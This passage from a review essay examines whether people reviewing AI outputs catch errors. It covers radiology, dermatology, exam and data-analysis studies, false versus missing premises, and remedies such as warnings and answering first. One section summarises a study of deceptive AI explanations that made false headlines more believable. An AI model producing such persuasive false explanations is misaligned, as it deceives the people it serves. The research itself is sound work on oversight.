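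Some of the step-by-step group's advantage came from better advice. GPT-4 was right about one more patient in 20 when asked to reason in steps than when asked for a short answer. If nine in ten radiologists follow a right diagnosis, that patient could add up to about 4.5 points to the group's accuracy, more than half of its 7.2-point lead. Spitzer and colleagues adjusted statistically for the difference in advice and still found an advantage. But the advantage disappeared when they kept only the patients for whom all three formats were right or all three were wrong. On those patients, the ranked-list group scored 95.8%, the step-by-step group 94.0%, the short-answer group 89.6%, and the group without AI 77.6%. This restriction also removed many patients for whom the format could have mattered, so the lost advantage doesn't prove that the reasoning was useless.

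The ranked list is the more surprising result, since doctors learn to consider several diagnoses to avoid fixing on one too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete. They cite research on fault trees, diagrams that list the possible causes of a failure, in which people overlooked missing causes more readily as the diagram named more of them. A diagnosis missing from the list is like a premise left out of an argument, and a longer list makes the omission harder to notice because readers stop asking what else there might be.

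### Exam problems too hard to check

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), a study from Arizona State University, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It examined how explanations affect people who can't check the answer for themselves. High-school graduates judged an AI's answers to eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges. Four answers were correct and four were incorrect, and participants earned $0.25 for every correct judgement.

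Five groups of 25 people were shown different material alongside the answer. One group saw no explanation, one saw the full reasoning trace (the text that the model, DeepSeek R1, produced before answering), and one saw a summary of the trace. The other two groups saw arguments that a second model wrote afterwards. One of these groups saw an argument in favour of the answer, and the other saw arguments both for and against it.

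| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument in favour | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Their figures for traces don't support this. People who saw a trace accepted 54.0% of wrong answers, and people who saw no explanation accepted 54.2%, so the catch rate was about 46% in both groups. Traces also cut the false alarm rate, the share of right answers rejected, from about 40% to 25%. Even on the researchers' measure of "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong, the group with no explanation did worst (47.3%, compared with 41.9% with traces).

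The case against one-sided arguments is a little stronger, since people who read them accepted wrong answers about four percentage points more often. But each percentage is based on roughly 100 judgements, so differences of less than about 14 points could plausibly be chance. The same limit applies to the result that Palod and colleagues emphasise most, that people who read both sides accepted fewer wrong answers.

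The data on helpfulness are more worrying for defenders of visible reasoning. When participants found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time and judged correctly 55.8% of the time. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted the answer 35.6% of the time and judged correctly 66.7% of the time. Feeling that they understood the AI's reasoning was a poor guide to whether the answer was right, much as an account based on fluency would predict.

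### Skin lesions, laypeople and doctors

The largest of these studies appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, after a preprint by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. In its first experiment, 623 people without medical training judged whether each of 12 skin photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. An AI also classified the photographs, getting ten right and two wrong. Participants saw the AI's prediction with either its confidence or one of three explanations: a heat map of the areas that had influenced the prediction, a set of similar images, or a rationale written by a language model.

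| What people saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Written rationale | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

The written rationale helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. Unlike the exam study, this one gives fairly direct evidence that an explanation can make errors harder to catch. The rationales more often made too much of ambiguous features, and only rarely described features that weren't there. For example, they presented a slight asymmetry in a harmless mole as a sign of melanoma, and a layperson had no way of judging how much asymmetry is normal.

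Laypeople still did better on average with the written rationale than with the prediction alone. The rationale raised their accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by an extra 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. The gain and loss would cancel out at the error rate e where 4.8 × (1 − e) = 6.5 × e, which is about 42%. Below that rate, the rationale raises average accuracy, provided people respond to it in the same way. Hospitals could reasonably make different choices based on these results, depending on whether they care more about average accuracy or the rare missed melanoma.

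In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians named up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs. Their accuracy barely changed when the AI was wrong, whatever explanation came with it. This is weak evidence that they resisted the wrong advice, because they had little accuracy to lose. The task was so hard that without AI their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time.

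Xu and colleagues also gave the task to 320 medical students and found that more of them were "deferential", meaning that they got cases right only when the AI did. That measure doesn't separate deference from lack of skill, because a student who rejects the AI's wrong answer and then gives a different wrong answer also counts as deferential.

Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that the physicians performed best with a prediction and no explanation. Written rationales raised their accuracy by about eight points less than predictions alone, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. With rationales, the physicians' confidence also tracked their accuracy much better than when they worked without AI. This is useful because a reviewer who knows when she is unsure knows when to look something up.

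### The case for hiding the reasoning

Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, would prefer that AI systems not give users reasons for their outputs at all. Their paper is an argument and reports no new experiment. Text such as "I initially assume X, but upon reconsidering" makes a system seem to deliberate, and many people also assume that machines are more accurate and objective than they are. Together, these make the system seem like an expert, and people often defer to experts instead of weighing the evidence themselves. Lack and colleagues cite a study in which an AI's explanation contradicted known medical facts and some participants concluded that "the model must know something I don't".

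They add that the displayed reasoning may not be how the model reached its answer. They want hospitals to treat AI more like a drug, which doctors can prescribe with confidence because trials show that it works, even if nobody fully understands how.

Reviewers don't always need an AI's stated reasoning to reflect how it reached its answer. If an AI writes that a scan shows a mass in the liver, a radiologist can check the scan, whatever led the model to make the claim. Unfaithful reasoning does more harm when it omits the premise that determined the answer, because the reviewer may then verify every stated reason without checking that premise.

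Lack and colleagues mainly demand evidence that displayed reasoning makes people better at rejecting wrong outputs. The radiology trial doesn't provide it, because the figures for step-by-step and short answers were nearly identical. Few studies look for such evidence. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, found that explanations helped clinicians' decisions in 23 of the 34 studies that measured this. Only six studies measured safety, of which two had positive results, two negative, one mixed and one showed no effect. Sánchez also found no direct test of whether the fluent text of generative models makes automation bias worse.

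### Expertise and access to the input

Explanations may help readers who know the field and can compare the explanation with the input, which would reconcile these results. Xu suggests the first condition in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, saying that an expert can test an explanation against what she already knows, whereas for a less experienced user "the explanation itself may become part of the evidence". Both the laypeople and the radiologists could see the relevant image, but only the radiologists could interpret it.

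Other medical studies fit this view reasonably well. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* found that dermatologists were 2.8 points more accurate when the AI gave explanations than when they used the same kind of AI without them. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists judged breast images alongside a ChatGPT risk estimate that was sometimes deliberately wrong. The wrong estimates reduced accuracy among those early in their training, but not among advanced trainees.

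Expertise isn't enough, however. The ranked list misled radiologists who had the same images as those who read step-by-step reasoning, and comparable training. The physicians in Pakistan were qualified and had the full case descriptions, but wrong advice still lowered their scores. Expertise seems to protect people from some of an explanation's persuasiveness, but there is no good evidence here that it helps them use the explanation to catch errors.

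The exam study's results are the opposite of what we would expect if explanations mainly helped knowledgeable people. Participants who said they knew the answer to a problem judged the AI's solution correctly 80.0% of the time when they saw only the solution, compared with 63.6% when they also saw the reasoning trace. Among those who had no idea how to solve the problem, the trace raised accuracy from 46.7% to 58.9%. Palod and colleagues chose problems that few participants could solve, so the first comparison probably rests on few judgements.

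The kind of explanation may matter as much as the reader. In the skin experiment, a language model wrote each rationale to support a verdict that another model had already reached, and the one-sided arguments in the exam study had the same purpose. Acceptance of wrong answers rose in both studies, though only slightly in the exam study. It did not rise among the radiologists or the readers of full traces, who saw reasoning that led up to the answer. A text written to defend a verdict is likely to leave out doubts, some of which working notes may preserve. This pattern comes from comparing different studies with different readers, so it is still an untested hypothesis.

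The second half of the reconciliation, access to the input, is harder to assess because participants in all of these experiments had the photograph, scan, case description or exam problem. The maze experiments described earlier suggest that an explanation is most useful when it makes checking easier, but a proper test would give the same experts the same explanations with and without the scan.

Access to the input also helps only if the input is right. If the scan belongs to another patient, even an experienced radiologist may check every step of the explanation against it and agree with them all.

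## Are false premises harder to catch than faulty reasoning?

The earlier error budget assumed that reviewers catch 60% of reasoning errors but only 30% of premise errors. The experiments so far suggest that the gap depends on the kind of premise error. When people can compare a false statement with its source, they seem to catch it about as often as they catch a contradiction. They catch missing premises much less often. False statements that a reviewer can't compare with anything may also be harder to catch, but there is less evidence about these.

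### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison needs several versions of the same output that differ only in the planted fault. The child's dose could supply three of them:

| Version | Weight stated | Calculation shown | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 31.8 kg | 31.8 × 15 | 477 mg |
| Premise error | 70 kg | 70 × 15 | 1,050 mg |
| Reasoning error | 31.8 kg | 31.8 × 15 | 1,050 mg |

The version with a false premise and the version with faulty reasoning both end in the same overdose, so that reviewers don't catch one more often just because its answer is stranger. Only some reviewers should see the child's true weight, because explanations for missed errors differ on how much access to the source would help. The sound version is used to measure how often reviewers report an error when there is none.

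No published experiment appears to meet all these conditions. Some studies plant only reasoning errors or don't distinguish between kinds of error. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), for example, compared four ways of displaying an AI's solution and found that people located the wrong step most accurately in an interactive graph.

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, came closest to a fair comparison. They planted a single error in some of GPT-5's solutions to arithmetic, factual and logic problems. Some errors were miscalculations, and others were false premises that contradicted the problem or an earlier step. Fifty people recruited in university classes could see the problem while they looked for errors in the solutions, which were laid out in six formats.

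Across all six formats, participants flagged 163 of 173 flawed solutions (94%) and 32 of 227 sound ones (14%). These totals count "I cannot determine" as a flag, and ten of the 163 were answers of that kind. Lim and colleagues don't report separate catch rates for miscalculations and false premises, but participants missed so few errors that the two rates can't have differed much unless one kind of error was rare. If half the flawed solutions had false premises, participants flagged at least 88% of those, even if all ten unflagged solutions were in that half.

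These were easy conditions for a reviewer. The solutions averaged fewer than four steps, more than 40% contained an error, and every false premise contradicted something on the screen. A pharmacist who checks hundreds of mostly correct orders has a much harder job.

Participants who found the faulty step also chose the type of error from a list, but they chose correctly in only 43 of 109 cases. Some of the options overlapped, which may explain part of this, but people can evidently notice that a step is wrong without knowing whether the error is in its facts or its logic. A pharmacist who senses that 1,050 mg is too high might redo the arithmetic, find nothing wrong, and approve the dose.

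### One explanation each for 800 people

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, do report catch rates by type of error. They showed 800 online workers one AI explanation each. Every explanation came with a photograph and a short description of a social situation, and reasoned step by step to a verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. The researchers started from explanations that they had checked for faults, and then altered most of them in one of three ways:

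- For a contradiction, they rewrote a step so that it conflicted with the rest of the reasoning.
- For an invented detail, they added something plausible that was in neither the photograph nor the description.
- For an omission, they deleted a step that the verdict depended on.

They then asked each person whether the reasoning contained "a factual or logical error".

| Planted fault | Share of people who flagged an error | d′ | Would pick the faulty one of a pair |
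|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.5 | 86% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 1.4 | 85% |
| Omission | 39.4% | 0.75 | 70% |
| None | 15.5% | | |

The last two columns follow from the percentages. In signal detection theory, d′ (pronounced "d-prime") measures how well people can tell faulty outputs from sound ones:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. It turns 50% into 0, 69.0% into 0.50 and 15.5% into −1.02, so d′ for contradictions is 0.50 + 1.02, or about 1.5. If people flagged faulty and sound outputs equally often, d′ would be 0. Under the model's assumptions, d′ stays the same if people merely become more suspicious. The last column converts d′ into the expected result on an easier test, in which someone sees a faulty and a sound explanation side by side and picks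 the faulty one.

An invented detail is a false premise, and anyone could check it against the photograph. People caught invented details almost as often as contradictions, and the difference of less than three points could easily be chance. So in this experiment, a false premise was no harder to catch than a contradiction when the evidence was in view.

Contradictions are an imperfect stand-in for reasoning errors, though. If a man is smiling in one step of an explanation but not in a later one, at least one of those statements is false, so the explanation also contains a premise error. Contradictions are also fairly conspicuous. People might more often miss a conclusion that subtly goes beyond its evidence. If so, visible false premises could even be easier to catch than typical reasoning errors.

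Omissions were clearly harder to catch. At these rates, reviewers would miss about 12 of 40 contradictions but 24 of 40 omissions. Reviewers can object to a sentence that contains a contradiction or an invented detail, but to catch an omission they have to think of something that isn't on the page.

Readers also have good reason to tolerate gaps, since people often leave out premises. *Do Natural Language Explanations Represent Valid Logical Arguments?* (2021) examined explanations that people had written for research datasets. About 26% lacked a reasonable premise that would have made the argument valid, while 11% contained an identifiable logical error. We usually fill such gaps correctly and without noticing. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some of their deleted steps may have seemed too obvious to mention. Someone who let such a gap pass didn't miss a real error, so the 39.4% may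 understate how well people notice omissions that matter.

Some of the deleted steps were inferences rather than facts, so the omission figure doesn't measure only missing premises. But the problem probably isn't limited to planted errors. When Park and colleagues had GPT-5.2 look for the same three faults in unaltered explanations from six AI models, it found omissions most often.

### Agreement and confident wording

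Half the explanations in the experiment ended in a verdict that matched the consensus of earlier human judges, and half ended in the opposite verdict. Whether the verdict matched greatly affected what people flagged.

| Planted fault | Flagged, accepted verdict | d′ | Flagged, opposite verdict | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 55% | 1.9 | 82% | 1.5 |
| Invented detail | 51% | 1.8 | 78% | 1.4 |
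| Omission | 31% | 1.3 | 48% | 0.6 |
| None | 4% | | 27% | |

People caught far more errors when the explanation reached a verdict that most of them rejected. But they also flagged far more explanations that had no planted error, and d′ was lower for every type of error. Disagreement seems to have made people more willing to object but no better at telling faulty reasoning from sound. The d′ values for accepted verdicts are uncertain, however, because the 4% is only a handful of people.

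Some of the 27% may not have been false alarms. A sound argument can't have a false conclusion, so if the opposite verdicts were wrong, the supposedly faultless explanations for them must have had something wrong or missing, and some of the people who objected may have found it. This problem doesn't arise for the accepted verdicts, and the three faults rank in the same order there.

A false premise may therefore be most dangerous when it leads to a conclusion the reviewer already believes. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) describes earlier work with a similar result, in which people gave more weight to inaccurate AI estimates that matched their own initial errors. If the pharmacist has just seen several heavy children, 1,050 mg may look right to her, and she will have less reason to ask about the weight.

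Park and colleagues also found that people who missed a planted error agreed with the verdict more than people who caught one (4.08 versus 3.30 on a seven-point scale) and said they would trust the system more (3.12 versus 1.99). This correlation alone can't show whether agreement made people less careful or missing the error made the verdict look better. The effect of changing the verdict is better evidence that agreement comes first, at least some of the time.

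The researchers also varied how confident the explanations sounded. Some used cautious words such as "might" and "perhaps", some were neutral, and others used confident wording such as "definitely" and "it is evident that". People flagged an error in 50.4% of the cautious explanations, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones. Their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system hardly changed.

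Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone makes people less likely to detect errors, and they report that the effect was strongest for omissions. They may be right, but the three percentages seem to include explanations with no planted fault, since they average 46%, while the three types of error average 58%. Part of the drop could therefore come from fewer false alarms. We would need the false alarm rate for each tone to know whether confident wording hides errors or just makes people more lenient.

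### Valid arguments for false headlines

Participants in both experiments had the problem or the photograph in front of them. *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*, an older study by Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), gives some idea of what happens when readers have no source for the premises other than the AI.

A valid argument can't lead from true premises to a false conclusion, so a valid argument for a false claim must have at least one false premise. One of the study's explanations supported the claim that Meryl Streep has won no Academy Awards with the premise that she "hasn't won any Academy Awards". The conclusion follows, but the premise is false because she has won three. An invalid argument for a false claim doesn't need a false premise. Another explanation supported the headline "Fauci Awarded Nobel Peace Prize" with the premise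 that he had received an honour for his research into HIV. Even if that were true, it wouldn't follow that the honour was a Nobel Prize.

Danry and colleagues had 1,192 people rate either news headlines or trivia statements on a scale from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, participants saw an AI system's verdict on whether the statement was true or false and could revise their answer. About half of these verdicts were wrong. Roughly half the participants also saw an explanation written by GPT-3, a model far weaker than today's. The researchers broke each explanation into premises and a conclusion and labelled the explanation valid or invalid.

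For false headlines, invalid arguments were less persuasive. Compared with honest feedback, wrong AI feedback raised belief in these headlines by 0.92 points when its argument was valid and by 0.57 points when it was invalid (β = −0.35, p = 0.02). The researchers write that invalid explanations "increase" belief, but the negative coefficient and their own interpretation both show that invalid explanations raised belief less than valid ones. Validity made no significant difference when the AI argued that a true headline was false, or for trivia statements.

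We would expect this if people can spot a bad step by reading closely but can't spot a false premise. The participants could consider whether an honour for HIV research amounts to a Nobel Prize, but they couldn't find out from the screen whether Fauci had received the honour.

The evidence is weak, however. The study used only 11 false headlines, four with valid arguments and seven with invalid ones. One of the seven was "Dick Cheney Hanged at GITMO", which many people would doubt regardless of the explanation. The effect may therefore come partly from which headlines were paired with which arguments.

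The labels are also debatable. For the headline "Putin Bombs Biden-Owned Villa in Ukraine", the AI reported that bombs had hit a highway past the village where Biden supposedly had a villa. The researchers labelled this argument valid, although bombs can hit a highway without hitting a nearby house. The paper also says the analysis covers only people who saw explanations, but its results table lists 11,780 ratings, the total for everyone who judged headlines. If the analysis included people who saw no explanation, the quality of the arguments can't have caused their ratings.

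A further analysis used GPT-4 to estimate how the public would see each misleading explanation. Belief in false headlines increased more when the premises seemed to support them (β = 1.26, p < 0.001). Whether the premises seemed true had no significant effect (β = 0.81). This could mean that readers judge whether the premises support the conclusion more than whether they are true, but the second estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect of plausible premises.

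People's sensitivity to bad reasoning also depends on who they think did the reasoning. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) had people rate the logic of sound and fallacious comments under different author labels. With no label, they rated sound comments 1.47 points higher than fallacious ones. The gap was 1.28 points when the label named an AI but only 0.42 when it named a human, which is hard to reconcile with a general habit of deferring to machines. Because the label affects how people rate reasoning, a comparison between premise errors and reasoning errors should use the same author label throughout.

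### What data analysts look at first

Even a reviewer with access to the source has to decide to look at it and know what to look for. For *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (2023), Gu, Shang and colleagues watched 22 professionals at a large software company check analyses by OpenAI's Code Interpreter, an early tool that answered questions about a dataset by writing and running code. The analysts could read the AI's explanation and code, and open the original data, the intermediate tables and the final result.

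Gu and colleagues distinguished checking the procedure, or what the AI did, from checking whether the data make sense. In 41 of the 52 checks they observed, the analyst started with the procedure. Only 25 included a stretch focused mainly on the data, although many analysts also glanced at tables while following the AI's steps.

Analysts often turned to the data because something had already made them suspicious. On 31 occasions, an analyst noticed a possible problem and kept investigating. In 17 of these, the analyst focused on the data next, and in 13 of those 17, the analyst had been following the procedure until then. This is a sensible way to investigate a suspicion, but it works poorly for premise errors, which may leave nothing suspicious in the procedure.

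In one task, the AI had to find the top five rated Nivea products. It filtered the data for the brand "Nivea" and ranked the results, but it missed the products listed under a separate brand, "Nivea Men". The steps looked reasonable to someone who believed that all Nivea products carried the same brand name. One analyst found the error by browsing the data tables and seeing the other brand.

Another task shows that a check can fail even when the analyst opens the data. The question was how many different products customers had returned, but the AI counted the total number of units. One analyst recalculated the answer by hand from the original data. However, he used the AI's explanation and code as his guide, so he misread the question in the same way, got the same number and approved the analysis.

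Gu and colleagues sorted the errors in their tasks into misread data, misread requests and wrong calculations, but they didn't compare how often analysts caught each kind. Such a comparison would have meant little anyway, because there were only 22 participants, working on different tasks while thinking aloud. The researchers noticed that analysts often found errors faster when the AI stated its assumptions. In a task about hotel rankings, the AI wrote that it was assuming a column headed "2021" gave each hotel's rank that year, and two analysts saw that this was wrong. But the researchers hadn't varied whether the AI stated its assumptions, so the tasks where it did may just have been easier.

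Newer AI agents still make this kind of mistake. *Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026) tested agents on reusing other researchers' published neuroscience data. It lists false assumptions about what the data mean separately from faulty processing. The agents made these assumptions without checking the raw data, the documentation or the original code, and some were based only on a confusingly named variable.

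### An experiment that could settle the question

Failures like these would suit a decisive experiment because they come from real work and researchers have already sorted them by type. Each case would need a sound version and three faulty ones: one with a false premise, one with a missing premise and one with a faulty reasoning step. In the dose example, the missing premise could be the child's kidney disease.

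The faults would have to be equally harmful and about equally well hidden. Those in the table at the start of this section aren't equally well hidden, because anyone who knows that 30 × 15 is 450 will notice that 31.8 × 15 can't be 1,050. The researchers could make the slip less obvious by using a longer calculation. They could also ask a separate group to rate how noticeable each fault is once someone has pointed it out.

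Half the reviewers would be able to open a correct source, and the other half would see only the output. For outputs with false premises, a further group would get a source that contains the same mistake, like the record that says 70 kg. Reviewers in that group could catch the mistake only by finding the number implausible or asking for other evidence, so the experiment should let them ask. The researchers would record who opened the source and ask everyone who flagged an output what was wrong with it.

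The different explanations for missed errors predict different results:

- If reviewers mainly lack the means to check, they should catch far fewer false premises than bad steps when they can't see the source, and about as many when they can.
- If the gap remains when the source is available, and the reviewers who miss false premises are mostly those who never opened it, effort or deference is the likelier cause.
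- If reviewers open the source, see the right number and still approve the wrong one, better access won't help them much. They may be trusting the AI over the evidence, as Vinas's physicians seem to have done.

The experiment would have to be large. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between catch rates of 60% and 50%, each condition needs about 385 judgements of faulty outputs. Three faults with and without a source, plus the group with the corrupted source, make seven conditions and about 2,700 such judgements. If only one output in ten is faulty, which is more than many real reviewers see, the total comes to about 27,000. It would be higher if each reviewer judged many outputs, because one person's judgements tend to resemble each other. Collecting that many from pharmacists or radiologists would be difficult, but Beck's study of emissions figures collected nearly 28,000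 from online workers.

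## Do warnings, forced first judgements and incentives make reviewers catch more?

Many remedies for missed errors are meant to change how the reviewer behaves. An organisation can warn her that the AI makes mistakes, ask for her own answer before she sees the AI's, or give her a stronger reason to be right. These remedies depend on her being able to find more errors by being more careful. That is plausible when she has the right information, as she did in nearly all the trials, but much less so when the record is wrong.

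### Warnings about AI error

A warning is supposed to lower the reviewer's trust before she sees any advice, so that she looks at the evidence for herself. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested this in three experiments. Participants played clinicians diagnosing an invented disease from tissue samples, based on whether each sample had more dark or light cells. A simulated AI suggested an answer for each of 60 samples. It was right about 50 and wrong about the 10 with one particular mix of colours.

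The first experiment involved 175 university students. Some read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and the rest read nothing about its accuracy. On the samples where the AI was wrong, these groups made errors 13%, 20% and 29% of the time, respectively. The difference between the first two groups could easily be chance, so it is unclear whether the wording matters when both notices mean the same thing. Only the difference between the "20% wrong" group and the uninformed group was significant, and only in the second half of the task, after the uninformed students had begun to follow the AI more.

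Those uninformed students later estimated that the AI had been wrong 22% of the time, close to the true figure of 17%. The students who had read a notice made worse estimates. People can evidently have a fair idea of how often an AI is wrong and still follow it when it is wrong.

In the second experiment, the warning gave no figure and said only that AI systems are not infallible and can be biased. People who read it made errors on about 17% of the samples where the AI was wrong, compared with about 30% for people who didn't. The third experiment repeated this test and added a group that worked without AI. The error rates were 32% with the warning and 35% without it, not a significant difference. People working alone made errors on only 4% of the same samples, so most of the harm from the AI's advice remained despite the warning.

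When the AI was switched off, people who had read the warning made errors on 15% of these samples, compared with 24% for people who hadn't read it and 6% for people who had never had AI advice. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning helped stop people from adopting the AI's mistake as their own, but the difference between 15% and 24% was not statistically significant, which weakens the evidence for this.

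### Lessons and instructions to be sceptical

If people need to know more about how AI fails, a short lesson might help more than a single sentence. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) tested this with 36 final-year high school students in Estonia. About half spent an average of four minutes reading a text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it well. The others read only a brief introduction. All the students then decided whether to use each of ChatGPT's solutions to eight maths puzzles. Four of the solutions were wrong.

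Students who had read the lesson rejected 51% of the wrong solutions, compared with 44% in the other group, but this difference could be due to chance. They also rejected 37% of the right solutions, compared with 19%, a statistically significant difference. The measure of discrimination introduced earlier, d′, was about 0.4 with the lesson and 0.7 without it, so there is no sign that the lesson made students better at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Some students may have rejected a solution because they wanted to solve the puzzle themselves, which would not be a false alarm in the usual sense.

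Other lessons may work better. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), an AI literacy intervention improved how students regulated their use of a language model in a science task.

Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested the effect of simply telling people to be cautious. Across four experiments, 131 people classified geometric shapes, or judged whether images were real or AI-generated, first alone and later with simulated AI advice. Half read instructions to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. The others read that the AI generally performed well and that they should use it, though their instructions also mentioned possible errors. The cautious group accepted almost as much wrong advice as the other group and benefited slightly less from right advice.

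The table gives these results as catch rates and false alarm rates. For the tissue samples, a "catch" means that the person answered correctly when the AI was wrong.

| Remedy | Catch rate without it | Catch rate with it | False alarm rate without it | False alarm rate with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "20% wrong" notice | 71% | 87% | Under 2% | Under 2% |
| General warning, first test | 70% | 83% | Under 2% | Under 2% |
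| General warning, second test | 65% | 68% | Under 2% | Under 2% |
| Four-minute lesson | 44% | 51% | 19% | 37% |
| Instruction to be cautious | 54% | 56% | 14% | 15% |

The warnings about tissue samples probably caused few false alarms because the task was easy. Anyone who looked closely could see which colour was in the majority, so a suspicious person who checked a correct suggestion would see that it was right. The maths puzzles were harder, and a suspicious student who couldn't solve one had no good way to tell whether her suspicion was justified.

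False alarms matter more when errors are rare. Suppose 20 outputs in 1,000 are wrong. At the rates in the table, the four-minute lesson would help reviewers catch one or two more of them, but they would also reject about 174 more sound outputs. If each rejection takes ten minutes to resolve, the extra false alarms would take 29 hours. Real reviewers would probably reject fewer outputs than these students, who saw wrong solutions half the time, but the gain from the lesson would probably be smaller too.

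A general warning does even less to catch a corrupted input. If a mistyped weight of 70 kg looks the same as a correct one, a more suspicious pharmacist will question the same share of both. If she had one child in five weighed again, she would catch about a fifth of the wrong weights, the same as if she had picked the children at random. A warning that names the fault, such as "this clinic often enters pounds as kilograms", might do better because she would know which fact to doubt.

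### Asking for the reviewer's answer first

Another remedy is to make the reviewer record her own answer before she sees the AI's. This should keep the AI's answer from shaping how she looks at the evidence, and any disagreement should make her look again. Medicine already used checklists and pauses, called "cognitive forcing", to make doctors think before acting. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos adapted the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021).

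They showed 199 online participants photographs of meals. For each meal, participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrates. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised and suggested replacements. In a quarter of the meals, it failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and so suggested replacing the wrong one. This is a premise error followed by reasonable advice, and participants could catch it by looking at the photograph.

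Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs, in which they answered first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it.

| | Right ingredient when the AI missed it | Followed the AI when it missed it | Right ingredient across all meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | | 42% |
| AI's suggestion at once | 8% | 64% | 56% |
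| Forcing designs | 27% | 48% | 57% |

Forcing people to think recovered nearly half of the accuracy they had lost to wrong advice, but it made almost no difference to accuracy across all meals. The AI was right on three-quarters of the meals, so the figures imply that people using the forcing designs did slightly worse on those meals, choosing the correct ingredient about 67% of the time, compared with 72% for people who saw the suggestion at once.

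The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than a 30-second wait. Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and people who liked the system they used tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. An organisation that chooses review software based on staff preferences may therefore get the version with which reviewers catch fewer errors.

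### Heart sounds from a failing AI

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports a less encouraging result from a trial with 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with two pictures of each sound on the screen. They had read that the AI was 96% accurate, but the researchers altered its recommendations so that accuracy fell from 90% in the first ten recordings to 60%, 50% and finally 0%.

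Half the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they heard the recording. The other half listened and answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. Overall accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, participants who had answered first scored 52%, and those who had seen the recommendation first scored 65%.

Answering first clearly didn't help in the trial, but the evidence that it did harm is weaker. The two groups' scores changed in significantly different ways over the four blocks. However, a gap as large as the one in the last block, taken alone, would arise by chance about 9% of the time, given how much scores varied among the 24 people in each group.

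The participants' first answers did not become significantly less accurate as the AI got worse, so many people in this group formed good judgements and then abandoned them. This is clearer evidence of strong automation bias than the pathologists' harmful switches, because the participants had given their own answers only moments before.

Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. Participants' confidence in their first answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI did, even though those answers were as accurate as before. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable, and only 18 did when asked about changes. The claim of 96% accuracy may have contributed, since it gave them little reason to blame the AI.

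The meal experiment may have had a better result because disagreements were easier to settle. If the AI's list left out the rice, people could see the rice in the photograph. A faint heart murmur is harder to be sure of, and the AI gave physicians no reasons to check against the recording. This explanation comes from comparing two very different experiments, so it needs a direct test.

In the last block, the researchers also corrupted the input by pairing each sound with pictures from a different recording, as an extra sign that the system was failing. They can't tell how much this mismatch contributed to the poor results, because the AI also began giving only wrong answers in that block.

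Participants' first answers stayed accurate despite the wrong pictures, probably because they could still rely on the sound. A careful listener could also have noticed the error, since the sound and the pictures didn't match. But if both had come from another patient, they would have matched. A physician could then have answered first, agreed with the AI, and given the patient a diagnosis that was correct only for the other person.

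### The pharmacist works out the dose first

The pharmacist faces the same difficulty. Suppose her hospital makes her enter a dose before showing her the AI's answer of 1,050 mg. Whether this exposes the wrong weight depends on where she gets the weight for her own calculation.

| Source of her weight | Weight | Her first answer | Compared with the AI's 1,050 mg |
|---|---|---|---|
| The child's record | 70 kg | 1,050 mg | The same |
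| A guess from the child's age | 25 kg | 375 mg | The AI's dose is 2.8 times as large |
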